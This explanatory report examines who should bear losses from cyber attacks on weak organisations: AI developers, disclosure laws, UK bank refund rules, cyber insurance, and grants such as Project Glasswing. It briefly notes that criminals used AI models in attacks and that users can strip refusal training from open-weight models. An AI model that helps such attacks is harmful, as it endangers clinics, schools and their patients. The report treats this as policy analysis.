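These laws work like a negligence rule, but they set the standard in advance. That helps small firms, which can't guess what a court will later call reasonable. The Texas law offers only modest protection because it shields firms from punitive damages, which are meant to punish, but not from having to compensate people for their losses. Many small firms would never have faced punitive damages. Firms can also meet a checklist on paper without acting on it, as Equifax did when it had a patching policy but didn't follow it. Economists could test the Texas law by comparing small firms' use of two-factor login there and in neighbouring states before and after September 2025.

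### The developer of the AI used in the attack

An AI company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. This lets it prevent some attacks on organisations it has never heard of, including those too weak to protect themselves. For example, the companies whose AI the FortiGate attacker used could have stopped part of that campaign with little effort if they had noticed it. The largest developers can also afford to compensate victims for a great deal of harm.

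The developer of an open-weight model can test it and train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can undo that training. Most ARTEX users seem to have chosen cheap models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and American or European victims might find it hard to collect damages from it. ARTEX's author used a pseudonym and may be even harder to collect from.

A victim suing a model's developer would first have to show that the attacker used that model, and investigators often cannot tell which model was used. The victim might then have to show that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose a developer's model helps with ten attacks that each cost a victim $100,000, and nine of the ten attackers would have switched to another model and succeeded if the developer had blocked them. Blocking all ten would have prevented only $100,000 of harm, but a court that ignored the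 other models could make the developer pay $1 million.

A developer that expects liability to cost it $1 million would spend up to that amount to avoid it, and the simplest way is to refuse most questions about computer security. Those refusals would also affect a school's IT contractor who wants to check the school's network. A bank could probably arrange special access, as the organisations with early access to Mythos did. Broad strict liability for AI developers could therefore leave the weakest defenders with worse tools while criminals moved to models without safeguards.

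A negligence rule fits better, because a court could ask whether the developer took precautions that cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. Monitoring user accounts for obvious intrusions would probably be one such precaution. For an open-weight model, the court would have to judge the precautions taken before release, when nobody knows exactly what people will do with the model.

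The law on liability for AI-assisted attacks is unsettled. The EU directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. This liability most clearly covers an agent that malfunctions. If a model instead does what a criminal asks, a victim would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect the model to refuse. A developer that gives a model away may also claim the open-source exemption, but it may not qualify if it does so as part of its business.

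The nearest American ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed after the suicide of a teenager who had used its app. The decision was preliminary and concerned harm to the app's own user, so it doesn't settle whether a developer is liable to a stranger whose computers a criminal attacked with the developer's model.

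### What disclosure laws have achieved

American states required organisations to tell people about data breaches long before anyone made software makers liable. California passed the first such law in 2002, and all fifty states had one by 2018. Because the states passed their laws in different years, economists can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

Breach notices can reduce harm in two ways. Customers who know about a breach can close accounts or freeze their credit reports, which stops a thief from opening most new accounts in their names. Companies may also improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending notices, and only this second effect prevents break-ins.

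The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. It used consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The study compared changes within each state after its law took effect with changes in other states over the same period, allowing for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

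The comparison would mislead if states passed laws because identity theft was already getting worse there, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. A more serious limitation is that the figures come from victims who complained, and most victims don't know how a thief got their details (56% in one survey the study cites). A notice could also prompt more people to complain, which would hide part of the laws' benefit.

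Kesari studied a longer period and separated the laws by what they require. Kesari compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity-theft reports followed a similar trend.

| Rule | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | about 3–5% fewer |
| Right of individuals to sue | about 3–5% fewer |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | about 10% fewer |
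| Duty to notify even if the data was encrypted | about 10% fewer |
| Duty to notify even if the risk of harm is low | about 5% more |

The last result is a reason not to require as much disclosure as possible. One plausible explanation is that people who receive many notices about trivial breaches start to ignore them all, as critics of the laws predicted. Telling a regulator had a larger effect, which is encouraging for weak defenders' customers, who may not know what to do with a notice. But states that adopt stricter rules may also be more active in other ways, so part of the 10% could come from better enforcement.

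In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, however, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later fall in the misuse of data. They describe these as precise estimates of no effect rather than inconclusive results. The finding about the number of breaches is weaker because a disclosure law makes companies report breaches that they would have kept secret. Romanosky and colleagues avoided that measure for this reason. If a law cut real breaches by 10% but raised the share that became public from 50% to 60%, the number on record would rise by 8%. The finding about misuse is harder to dismiss and directly conflicts with the other two studies.

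Data breach disclosure laws seem to improve companies' security only a little. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tracked the web-server software of 213,810 companies before and after California passed its law, and compared companies based there with companies elsewhere. The law made Californian companies' software 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or about ten days by one estimate. Ten days can matter when criminals attack soon after a patch comes out, but a company that is a year behind remains very exposed.

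The effect was strongest among larger companies, which limits its value for weak defenders. A listed company can lose customers and see its share price fall, but a village clinic has no share price and its patients may have nowhere else to go. Even for listed companies, an earlier study cited by Romanosky and colleagues put the share price fall at only 0.6% on the day of the news, and it did not last.

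If notices work mainly by helping customers protect themselves, AI may make them less useful. The studies cover years when criminals needed time to sort through stolen data. A notice that arrives a month after a breach helps less if a language model has already picked out the people worth defrauding. Shorter deadlines would help, and so would protection that starts without the customer having to read a notice or act on it, such as the automatic enrollment in identity-theft protection that Kesari suggests.

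## Moving losses to banks and insurers

A bank can protect customers who never read a breach notice, because it can stop a suspicious payment or refund it. The law can give banks a reason to do this by making them bear their customers' losses. Organisations can also move their own losses to an insurer by contract.

The argument for moving losses to banks and insurers is that they can learn more from those losses than their customers can. A person may experience one serious fraud in a lifetime, while a bank that handles thousands of cases can see which accounts the money went to. An insurer can see which badly protected systems lead to claims. Both can then demand better protection or supply it themselves.

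Moving losses to a company can work even if the company bears only part of them. Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to fraud, and checks that cost £2 million would halve the losses. If the bank refunds nothing, it saves £2 million by doing without the checks. If it refunds half of all losses, the checks save it £2.5 million in refunds, which is more than they cost, so it introduces them.

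### Disputed withdrawals at cash machines

The standard example comes from the early years of cash machines. Anderson and Moore write that when a customer disputed a transaction, an American bank generally had to give a refund or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks usually avoided refunds by insisting that their system was secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

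The banks with less at stake spent more, possibly because they spent the money on winning disputes rather than on stopping thieves. Ross Anderson's *Economics* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, notes that companies often design security mechanisms to shift liability to others. A bank that rejects complaints also loses its best source of information about how thieves get in.

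The two countries differed in other ways that could have affected fraud, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect was. British law has since moved closer to the American rule, and banks now refund almost all card fraud. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending between 2016 and 2025. The number of cases doubled to 3.8 million, but the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Banks seem to have got much better at limiting what each theft costs them, though chip cards and other technology would have helped under any rule.

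### Britain's refund rule

In those cases a thief makes the payment, but in authorised push payment fraud the victim makes it, after a criminal has posed as a bank, a supplier or a seller of goods that don't exist. Banks long held customers responsible for these losses. From 2019 many banks followed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% for most other firms.

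On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment networks, began requiring banks to refund scam victims. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. A bank can refuse if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to avoid the scam.

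Sharing the cost was the larger change. The receiving bank, whose customer is the criminal or a money mule, generally paid nothing before the rule. If a victim now sends £10,000 to a mule's account, the bank that opened the account owes up to £5,000. That liability gives the bank a reason to check new customers and freeze suspicious accounts, which victims cannot do.

The rule protects only some weak defenders. It covers individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. A parts maker with 30 employees has no right to a refund. The rule also excludes payments sent abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to UK Finance, victims in 2025 got back 64% of the money lost from personal accounts but only 46% of the money lost from business accounts.

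### Fraud before and after the rule

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the policy. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared scams in the rule's first year with those in 2023, using data from firms that handle 95% of transfers on Faster Payments, the main British network for instant payments. It allowed for a yearly peak in summer and counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, and the share that payment firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

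The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and looked instead at which firms improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is what one would expect if the new cost drove the change, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve in the next anyway. Frontier Economics also notes in the technical report that other measures were introduced at about the same time. The regulator had extended a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the name the payer typed, and a law of October 2024 gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments.

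UK Finance's own figures show losses rising, because it counts a scam when the bank closes the case rather than when the victim pays. UK Finance (2026) objected in its response to the evaluation that counting by payment date misses scams that take a long time to surface. Frontier Economics replied that many investment scams in the 2025 figures began before the rule, because victims take up to 18 months on average to report them.

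| Year in which the bank closed the case | All losses | Investment scams | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £460m | £108m | £352m |
| 2024 | £484m | £158m | £326m |
| 2025 | £576m | £222m | £355m |

Investment scams explain most of the increase since 2023, but not all of the difference between the figures. Without them, UK Finance's total was flat between 2023 and 2025 instead of a fifth lower. That total also includes payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that these cost individuals £39 million more in 2025 than in 2023. Subtracting that increase would leave a fall of about 10%, or less if some of it came from investment scams, which were already excluded. The rule probably reduced the fraud it covers, but perhaps by less than 21%.

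More recent figures are less encouraging. Losses in cases closed in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses to advance-fee scams, such as deposits for holiday rentals that don't exist, rose by 73%. Old cases are less likely to explain that increase, because people usually discover a fake holiday rental sooner than a fake investment.

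How much refunds rose also depends on the measure. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their money in the first 18 months, but this figure excludes claims outside the rule. By UK Finance's wider measure, individuals got back 68% of their losses in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. This measure includes money recovered from the criminal's account as well as refunds from banks, and more of the recent losses were outside the rule. Customers of firms that had never joined the voluntary code gained the most, though those firms still refunded only 21% to 45% of losses.

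Frontier Economics put the extra cost to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for preventing fraud. Refunds cost the industry no more than before, because the fall in fraud offset higher refund rates. Subtracting the extra cost from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, but this result is fragile. If scams not yet reported fell in the same proportion, the benefit grows by £18 million. If the whole £39 million increase in payments abroad was also fraud diverted by the rule, the two adjustments together leave a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

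### Whether refunds made people careless

A customer who expects a refund might take less care. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this, and banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. The low rejection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because banks complained that the standard of care is hard to apply. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for carelessness, while others rejected none.

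Few people knew about the rule, which is a better reason to doubt that it had made them careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers were aware of it, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. The first year therefore can't show what people will do once most of them expect a refund. Customers who were never deceived could also make more false claims. Banks confirmed such fraud in only 0.5% of claims by value, but a few banks suspected more than they could prove.

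Customers also have reasons to be careful even if they will be refunded. Victims may still lose the first £100, spend days on the phone and feel ashamed. Banks lose only money, so the rule changes their incentives much more than their customers'.

### Singapore and Australia

British banks object that they alone must pay, although most scams start elsewhere. In UK Finance's 2025 data, 66% of cases began online and 17% by phone or text message. The banks would gain if technology companies shared the cost, but their objection fits the least-cost avoider principle. A social media company can remove a fake advertisement before thousands of people see it, while each victim's bank sees only the payment.

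Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses by fault. It sets duties for banks, such as a 12-hour delay on risky actions after someone sets up a new login device, and for phone companies, such as filtering scam texts. The bank pays if it failed in a duty, the phone company pays if only it failed, and the customer bears the loss if neither did. The framework covers phishing in which a criminal uses stolen login details, but not payments that victims were tricked into making themselves, so it excludes most of what the British rule covers.

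Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires digital platforms, as well as banks and phone companies, to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Firms that don't can be fined tens of millions of Australian dollars. Victims have no automatic right to a refund but can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties. The framework covers more of the companies that could stop a scam than the British approach does, but the British approach is simpler for victims because they don't have to show which company was at fault.

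### AI-assisted impersonation

Language models can write a convincing fake message from a supplier, and voice cloning can imitate a relative or a manager. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance blamed AI for a "lower barrier for entry" to fraud in 2025. The consumer group Which? also linked the rise in losses to more sophisticated, AI-driven scams.

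The detailed figures fit this explanation only partly. Voice cloning should help most with frauds in which the criminal poses as a particular person or institution, but losses to these frauds fell in 2025. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%, to £55.5 million, the lowest since the series began in 2020, and losses to those posing as a company's chief executive fell by 53%, to £5.6 million. AI could have made these attempts more convincing while name checks and warnings stopped more of them. The growth was in frauds involving fake investments, goods and romances, where the account name may match and the victim believes the purchase is genuine. AI can help criminals with these frauds too, by producing advertisements and keeping up months of friendly messages, but the figures don't show which criminals used it.

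One advantage of a refund rule as AI improves is that the bank's defence doesn't depend on the victim spotting the deception. A scammer who imitates a manager's voice perfectly still needs the victim to send money to an account, and the receiving bank can notice that the account is two days old and forwards everything it receives.

Most break-ins offer no similar chance to intervene. When a ransomware gang encrypts a clinic's files, nobody can delay the encryption for a day while staff check it, as a bank can with a payment. The loss is also harder to measure. A bank knows the exact value of a fraudulent payment, but the loss from a break-in includes idle staff, copied records and delayed treatment. The British results are therefore relevant to break-ins only where the attacker goes on to steal money through a bank.

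### How cyber insurance changes precautions

Insurance is the nearest equivalent for other losses. After an attack, a cyber policy commonly pays for investigators, data recovery, lost income and claims from customers. People disagree about whether it should also pay ransoms.

The basic price of insurance is the chance of a claim times its average size. If a clinic has a 4% chance each year of an attack that costs the insurer £100,000, the premium must be at least £4,000, plus the insurer's expenses. Two-factor login that halves the chance would save the insurer £2,000 a year on average. If the insurer passes on that saving, a clinic that can install two-factor login for £1,500 has a reason to do so. An insurer can also refuse to sell a policy without it. Anderson and Moore describe the hope that this process would spread good practice and, over time, produce the data needed to price the risk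 accurately.

Adverse selection limits insurance when the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose half the clinics have a 1% chance of a £100,000 loss and half have a 5% chance. A single premium would have to be £3,000 to cover expected losses. If careful clinics will pay no more than £2,000, they leave, and the premium for the rest rises to £5,000. Anderson and Moore describe the same problem in the software market, using George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one, so sellers offer only the bad ones.

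Insurers therefore ask applicants about their controls and scan their internet-facing systems. Scans are harder to fake than answers on a form. Assurances based only on paperwork can even attract untrustworthy customers. In a study that Anderson and Moore cite, about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those with one company's certificate.

Insurers limit moral hazard by making the firm pay the first part of any loss and by treating false answers on the application as grounds to cancel the policy. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a small electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, claiming that the manufacturer had misstated its use of two-factor login. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. Strict enforcement discourages careless answers, but it is hard on a firm whose owner doesn't understand the form and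 learns only after an attack that the firm isn't covered.

An insurer also cares only about losses it has to pay, so if its policy covers a clinic's recovery costs but not its patients' losses, it has no reason to demand precautions that mainly protect patients. Requiring clinics to carry liability insurance could change this. The clinic in the earlier example refused to spend $30,000 a year on protection because it owned too little to pay for the harm to its patients. Without that protection, a policy covering both the clinic and its patients would cost at least $105,000 a year, so a clinic required to hold one would buy the protection, or close if it couldn't afford it.

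### Many losses at once

Cyber insurers can face many claims at once because their customers use the same software, whereas house insurers seldom face thousands of fires on the same night. Anderson and Moore cite research by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria that gives this risk as a reason the early cyber insurance market stayed small. They add that if the law made software makers liable for all losses from flaws in their products, Microsoft would probably be unable to buy insurance.

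The premium rises even if the average loss does not. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 2% chance of a £100,000 loss. If the attacks are unrelated, it expects 20 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 35. It can charge £2,000 a clinic and keep a modest reserve.

Now suppose that half of those losses come from a shared booking system. The system is safe in 49 years out of 50, but in the other year an attacker uses one flaw to hit 500 clinics. The average is still 20 claims a year, but the insurer must be able to pay about £50 million in a bad year. If investors want £4 million a year for putting that capital at risk, the premium has to rise from £2,000 to £6,000. Careful clinics may then decide to go without insurance. An insurer can reduce the problem by covering clinics that use different systems, or by buying insurance of its own, but a flaw in a widely used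 program can affect customers in every country.

AI could worsen the years when one software flaw causes many claims. Attackers' shortage of labour also protected insurers by limiting how many claims a flaw could cause before customers installed the patch. An attacker who can run hundreds of AI agents at once is much less limited. This may matter more to insurers than a steady rise in ordinary attacks, which they can cover by raising prices.

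Insurers also limit their exposure through exclusions. After NotPetya, several refused to pay the drug maker Merck, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. Since March of that year, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This exclusion makes the remaining risk easier to insure, but it leaves small firms without cover for the attacks they can do least about.

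Cyber insurance prices respond to past claims. American premiums more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, after a wave of ransomware, and have since fallen from their peak, according to the broker Marsh's index. Most policies last a year, so one sold in March 2026 keeps its price until March 2027, however attackers use ARTEX and similar frameworks in the meantime. Any effect of the autumn's attacks on premiums would reach customers gradually, as policies renew.

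### What claims data show about controls

Insurers and brokers can compare customers' precautions with their later claims, which few other organisations can do. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with records of their claims. Clients that used automated tools to apply secure settings across their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Those that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one. Those that used two-factor login were about 1.4 times less likely to have one, but only when it covered all remote and administrator access.

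Those figures are associations, and they probably exaggerate what each control would do by itself. A firm that automates its settings usually has competent technical staff, who also make backups and remove old accounts. A village school that bought the same tool would still lack those staff. The clients had also all bought insurance through a large broker, so the data exclude firms that insurers had turned down and small firms that never applied. As in the British government's survey, the clients reported their own practices.

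Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems, avoids the last problem. It reported in 2024 that customers with one type of Cisco firewall device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without. For Fortinet devices, the kind in the FortiGate campaign, they were about twice as likely. Part of the difference could arise because businesses with these devices have office networks to protect, while many without them keep everything in cloud services and may be smaller. Replacing a device would also do little good if the new one were just as badly configured.

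Claims data leave out some attacks. If a policy makes the customer pay the first £10,000, a £6,000 incident never becomes a claim, so a control that reduces large losses to small ones can appear to have prevented the attacks. Both outcomes are equally good for the insurer, but a clinic learns less from the claims about how often it will have to deal with an intruder.

For a better test, an insurer could offer free help with a security control, such as two-factor login, to a random half of its small customers and compare the two halves' claims two years later. The test would need many thousands of customers because few claim in any year. If 2% normally claim and the control prevents a quarter of claims, two groups of 1,000 would be expected to make about 20 and 15 claims, a difference that chance could easily produce.

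A substantial minority of small organisations have cyber insurance, but the cover is often limited. In the 2025 edition of the British survey, 45% of all businesses and 62% of small businesses reported having some, the latter up from 49% a year earlier. Many had it as part of a wider policy, which may pay less and impose fewer security requirements than a separate cyber policy. Those firms may get some money after an attack without having had much reason to prevent it.

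### When moving a loss reduces it

Banks are a favourable case because they know what each fraud cost, they can stop or delay the payment, and most can easily afford the refunds. At most of the firms that Frontier Economics examined, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%. A refund rule that large banks can afford could push a small payment company out of the market.

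Cyber insurers meet the conditions less fully. They can measure repair bills and lost sales fairly well, but not harm to patients or the later misuse of copied records. They also have less control. An insurer can warn a customer about an exposed firewall or refuse to renew the policy, but it usually can't change the customer's password. Insurers have enough capital to cover separate attacks on separate firms, but their capital is least certain to be enough when one flaw affects all the firms.

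Insurance should therefore be most useful to a small firm that has some technical help and faces ordinary, unrelated attacks. The firm can learn from the insurer's requirements which precautions to take first, and the premium gives it a reason to take them. Insurance is much less useful to a clinic that can't meet the requirements, because the insurer will turn it away or charge more than it can pay. Insurance suits volunteer maintainers least, because most of the losses from a flaw in their software fall on strangers who have no contract with them.

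## Protecting weak organisations directly

Somebody else can pay for a weak organisation's protection, or do the work for it. Other measures can fail to protect a small clinic, for example, because an insurer that turns it away leaves it as exposed as before, and a court can't collect damages that the clinic has no money to pay.

### Help instead of penalties

The clinic in the earlier examples could spend $30,000 a year on protection that would prevent an expected loss of $105,000, only $5,000 of which would fall on the clinic itself. A grant of just over $25,000 would lead the clinic to buy the protection, and society would gain $75,000 a year. Requiring the clinic to compensate its patients, up to the $200,000 it has in assets, would not be enough on its own, but it would reduce the grant needed to just over $10,000.

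The money can come from a stronger organisation. In the weakest-link model, a bank that shares a system with a clinic can profit by paying for the clinic's protection, because the bank's own extra effort achieves nothing while the clinic stays weak. When organisations can infect one another, a subsidy can protect more of them than it pays for. None of the 21 clinics that exchange files would buy $5,000 of protection while the others had none, but once seven had it, the other 14 would find it worth buying. A hospital that depends on all 21 could therefore get them all protected by spending $35,000 on the first seven. It wouldn't have to pay again the next year, because protection would by then be worth $10,000 to each clinic.

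A grant does less for a clinic that lacks skill, because someone still has to choose a product, install it and respond to its warnings. Some of the money also goes to organisations that would have bought the same protection anyway. If that is true of 60 out of 100 organisations that each receive $1,000, the programme spends $2,500 for each additional organisation it protects.

### Secure defaults and automatic updates

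Small organisations seldom change default settings, so their protection depends largely on the defaults that software makers and cloud providers choose.

In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on two-factor login and related protections by default for new business customers of its cloud login service. Alex Weinert, who then ran identity security at Microsoft, reported in 2022 that organisations with these defaults had 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's customers as a whole, and that most had left the settings on. New customers may be smaller and less attractive to criminals, so the defaults probably don't explain the whole difference. Google enrolled 150 million people in two-step login in 2021 and reported that break-ins to their accounts then fell by half.

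Attackers adapt when a software company makes a default setting safer. In 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros, small programs inside documents, in files from the internet. Proofpoint, an email-security company, found that criminals' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using other kinds of harmful attachment rose by nearly 175%. The change still helped, because criminals had to give up a method that worked well, but the fall in macro use alone overstates the benefit.

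Automatic updates can also spread one mistake to everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. An attacker who gets into the maker's systems can also send out a harmful update, which is how NotPetya spread through the Ukrainian accounting program. Makers can limit both dangers by sending an update to a small share of customers first, but this leaves the rest exposed for longer.

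CISA responded to agentic attack frameworks by urging steps that included removing systems from the internet, patching promptly, using phishing-resistant two-factor login, dividing networks into sections and rehearsing the response to a break-in. Default settings can handle only some of these. A firewall's maker can keep the firewall's control page off the internet and install patches automatically, but only someone who knows a hospital can decide which of its machines need to communicate with each other, or who may disconnect a ward's computers at night.

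Makers also have reasons to choose weaker defaults. Two-factor login leads to support calls from customers who have lost their phones, and some makers sell security as an extra. Microsoft charged more for some detailed security logs until a 2023 break-in at American government agencies led it to include them in cheaper plans.

### Warnings and quarantine

Anyone can scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, so a government agency or a researcher can warn the owners before criminals find the machines. The evidence on how well these warnings work is unusually good, because researchers can warn a random selection of owners and later scan everyone's machines again.

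In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues warned some operators whose systems had Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software that many websites use. *The Matter of Heartbleed* reports that 39.5% of the warned group had patched after eight days, compared with 26.8% of the control group, or about one extra repair for every eight warnings.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested different kinds of warning about three less famous security problems, including industrial equipment that anyone could reach from the internet. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's listed contact worked better than the other warnings, including those sent through national response teams. These emails improved the repair rate, but most recipients did nothing, many repairs were only partial, and reminders had no further effect.

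For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports to warn the owners of vulnerable websites. Only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone who could act on them. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the flaw, but they account for only 2.3% of the reports sent. A month later, about three quarters of the sites were still open to attack. The main obstacle was therefore reaching the owner. A small firm's listed address may belong to a web designer who left years ago, and a stranger's email about a security problem looks a lot like phishing.

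Warnings from a government agency may have more success. CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 about flaws that ransomware gangs use, and in 852 cases (49%) the owner patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline. CISA had no control group, though, so some of these owners might have acted without a warning. In the Heartbleed experiment, more than a quarter of the unwarned operators patched within eight days.

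An internet provider can make a warning much harder to ignore by quarantining customers with infected devices, so that their connection opens only a page explaining the problem and a few sites that help to fix it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this with home customers whose cameras, routers or other devices were infected with Mirai, a program that uses infected devices to attack others. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had removed it. Warning customers by email alone had no measurable effect.

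The 92% figure overstates the effect of quarantine, because 58% to 74% of infections disappeared where nobody received a warning. Mirai stays only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removes it. Compared with those rates, quarantine added 18 to 34 percentage points, still much more than email did. The study was small, with 220 customers across its two parts.

Quarantine suits households better than hospitals, where cutting off the connection could interrupt care. The provider has to pay for support calls and may annoy its customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the infected devices would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues expect these weak incentives to keep more providers from adopting quarantine. Warnings and quarantine may also come too late against AI-assisted attacks, some of which succeed in under three hours.

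### Cyber Essentials

A small firm may be willing to improve its security but not know where to begin. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme started in 2014, gives it five controls to put in place: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limited user accounts and malware protection. The firm answers a questionnaire, which an assessor checks. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test. Certification costs a micro business about £320 a year, plus tax and the cost of any improvements. Smaller British organisations that certify all their systems can also get £25,000 of cyber insurance.

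The NCSC advertises that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. This appears to be a raw comparison, and firms that seek a certificate tend to be better run, so the figure probably exaggerates the scheme's effect. Suppose 1,000 certified firms make two claims in a year and 1,000 other firms make 25, a difference of 92%. If the certified firms would have made only four claims without the certificate, it prevented half of their claims. The available figures don't show how many claims the certified firms would otherwise have made.

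*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such et al., 2019) gives further evidence that the controls work. It examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and found that the five controls removed or reduced the danger from about 99% of them. The result shows what the controls can do when someone applies them properly, whereas a questionnaire depends partly on what the firm reports about itself.

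The wealth manager St. James's Place required the more than 2,800 small advice firms that sell its products to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. Security incidents fell by about 80%. Because every firm had to take part, the fall can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to get certified, though incidents might have fallen for other reasons in the same period. The case also fits the weakest-link argument, since a break-in at one adviser can expose the wealth manager's clients.

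Few firms join the scheme unless a customer insists. In the 2025 edition of the British survey, only about 3% of businesses said they held the certificate. The scheme also gives firms 14 days to patch serious flaws, which is now often too long.

### Public grants and free services

Schools and councils often need money before they can meet any standard. In 2021 the US Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, worth $1 billion over four years, and required states to pass most of it on to local governments. By August 2024 the program had provided about $172 million for 839 projects, or about $205,000 each, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. These figures don't show whether break-ins became rarer.

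Shared services cost far less for each organisation. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit CIS, offered more than 18,000 state and local bodies free threat warnings, help after attacks and a filter that blocks known harmful websites. Federal funding of roughly $27 million a year came to about $1,500 per member. The filter is particularly useful to a small council because it needs only one settings change and then works without staff.

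Federal support has since shrunk. CISA stopped funding the MS-ISAC at the end of September 2025, and the MS-ISAC began charging for membership. The grant programme's legal authority first lapsed at the same time. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes states and local governments struggling in 2026 to close the gaps left by cancelled federal support, and names both programmes. A membership fee matters little to a large state, but it discourages the smallest members, who gained most from a service they didn't have to run.

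Schools have a separate federal pilot, worth $200 million over three years. The Federal Communications Commission received 2,734 applications for a total of $3.7 billion and chose 707 schools, libraries and groups of them. The pilot could cover only about 5% of the amount requested, and each participant gets an average of about $94,000 a year. Applying also takes time and skill, so the schools that most need help may be the least likely to apply.

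Anthropic's programme for state and local governments offers weekly training and up to $15 million in credits for its publicly available models, with a limit of $100,000 for each smaller government. If every recipient got the maximum, the credits would cover 150 of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States. According to StateScoop, Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 flaws within hours. Villages don't have a security team to do this work, and the credits don't cover the cost of hiring one.

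### Project Glasswing

AI companies can also give defenders strong models before attackers have anything as good. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

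In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water, health care and communications sectors. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. No clinic or village school could meet that standard, but it is a reasonable one because if Microsoft removes a flaw from Windows, the repair can reach every clinic that uses Windows, whereas a clinic with the model could protect only itself.

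The criterion leaves out the makers of specialised products. A company that sells a booking system to 300 clinics affects far fewer than 100 million people, yet those clinics depend completely on the system. The company may have only a few programmers and no security team, so it would need more help using the model than Microsoft would.

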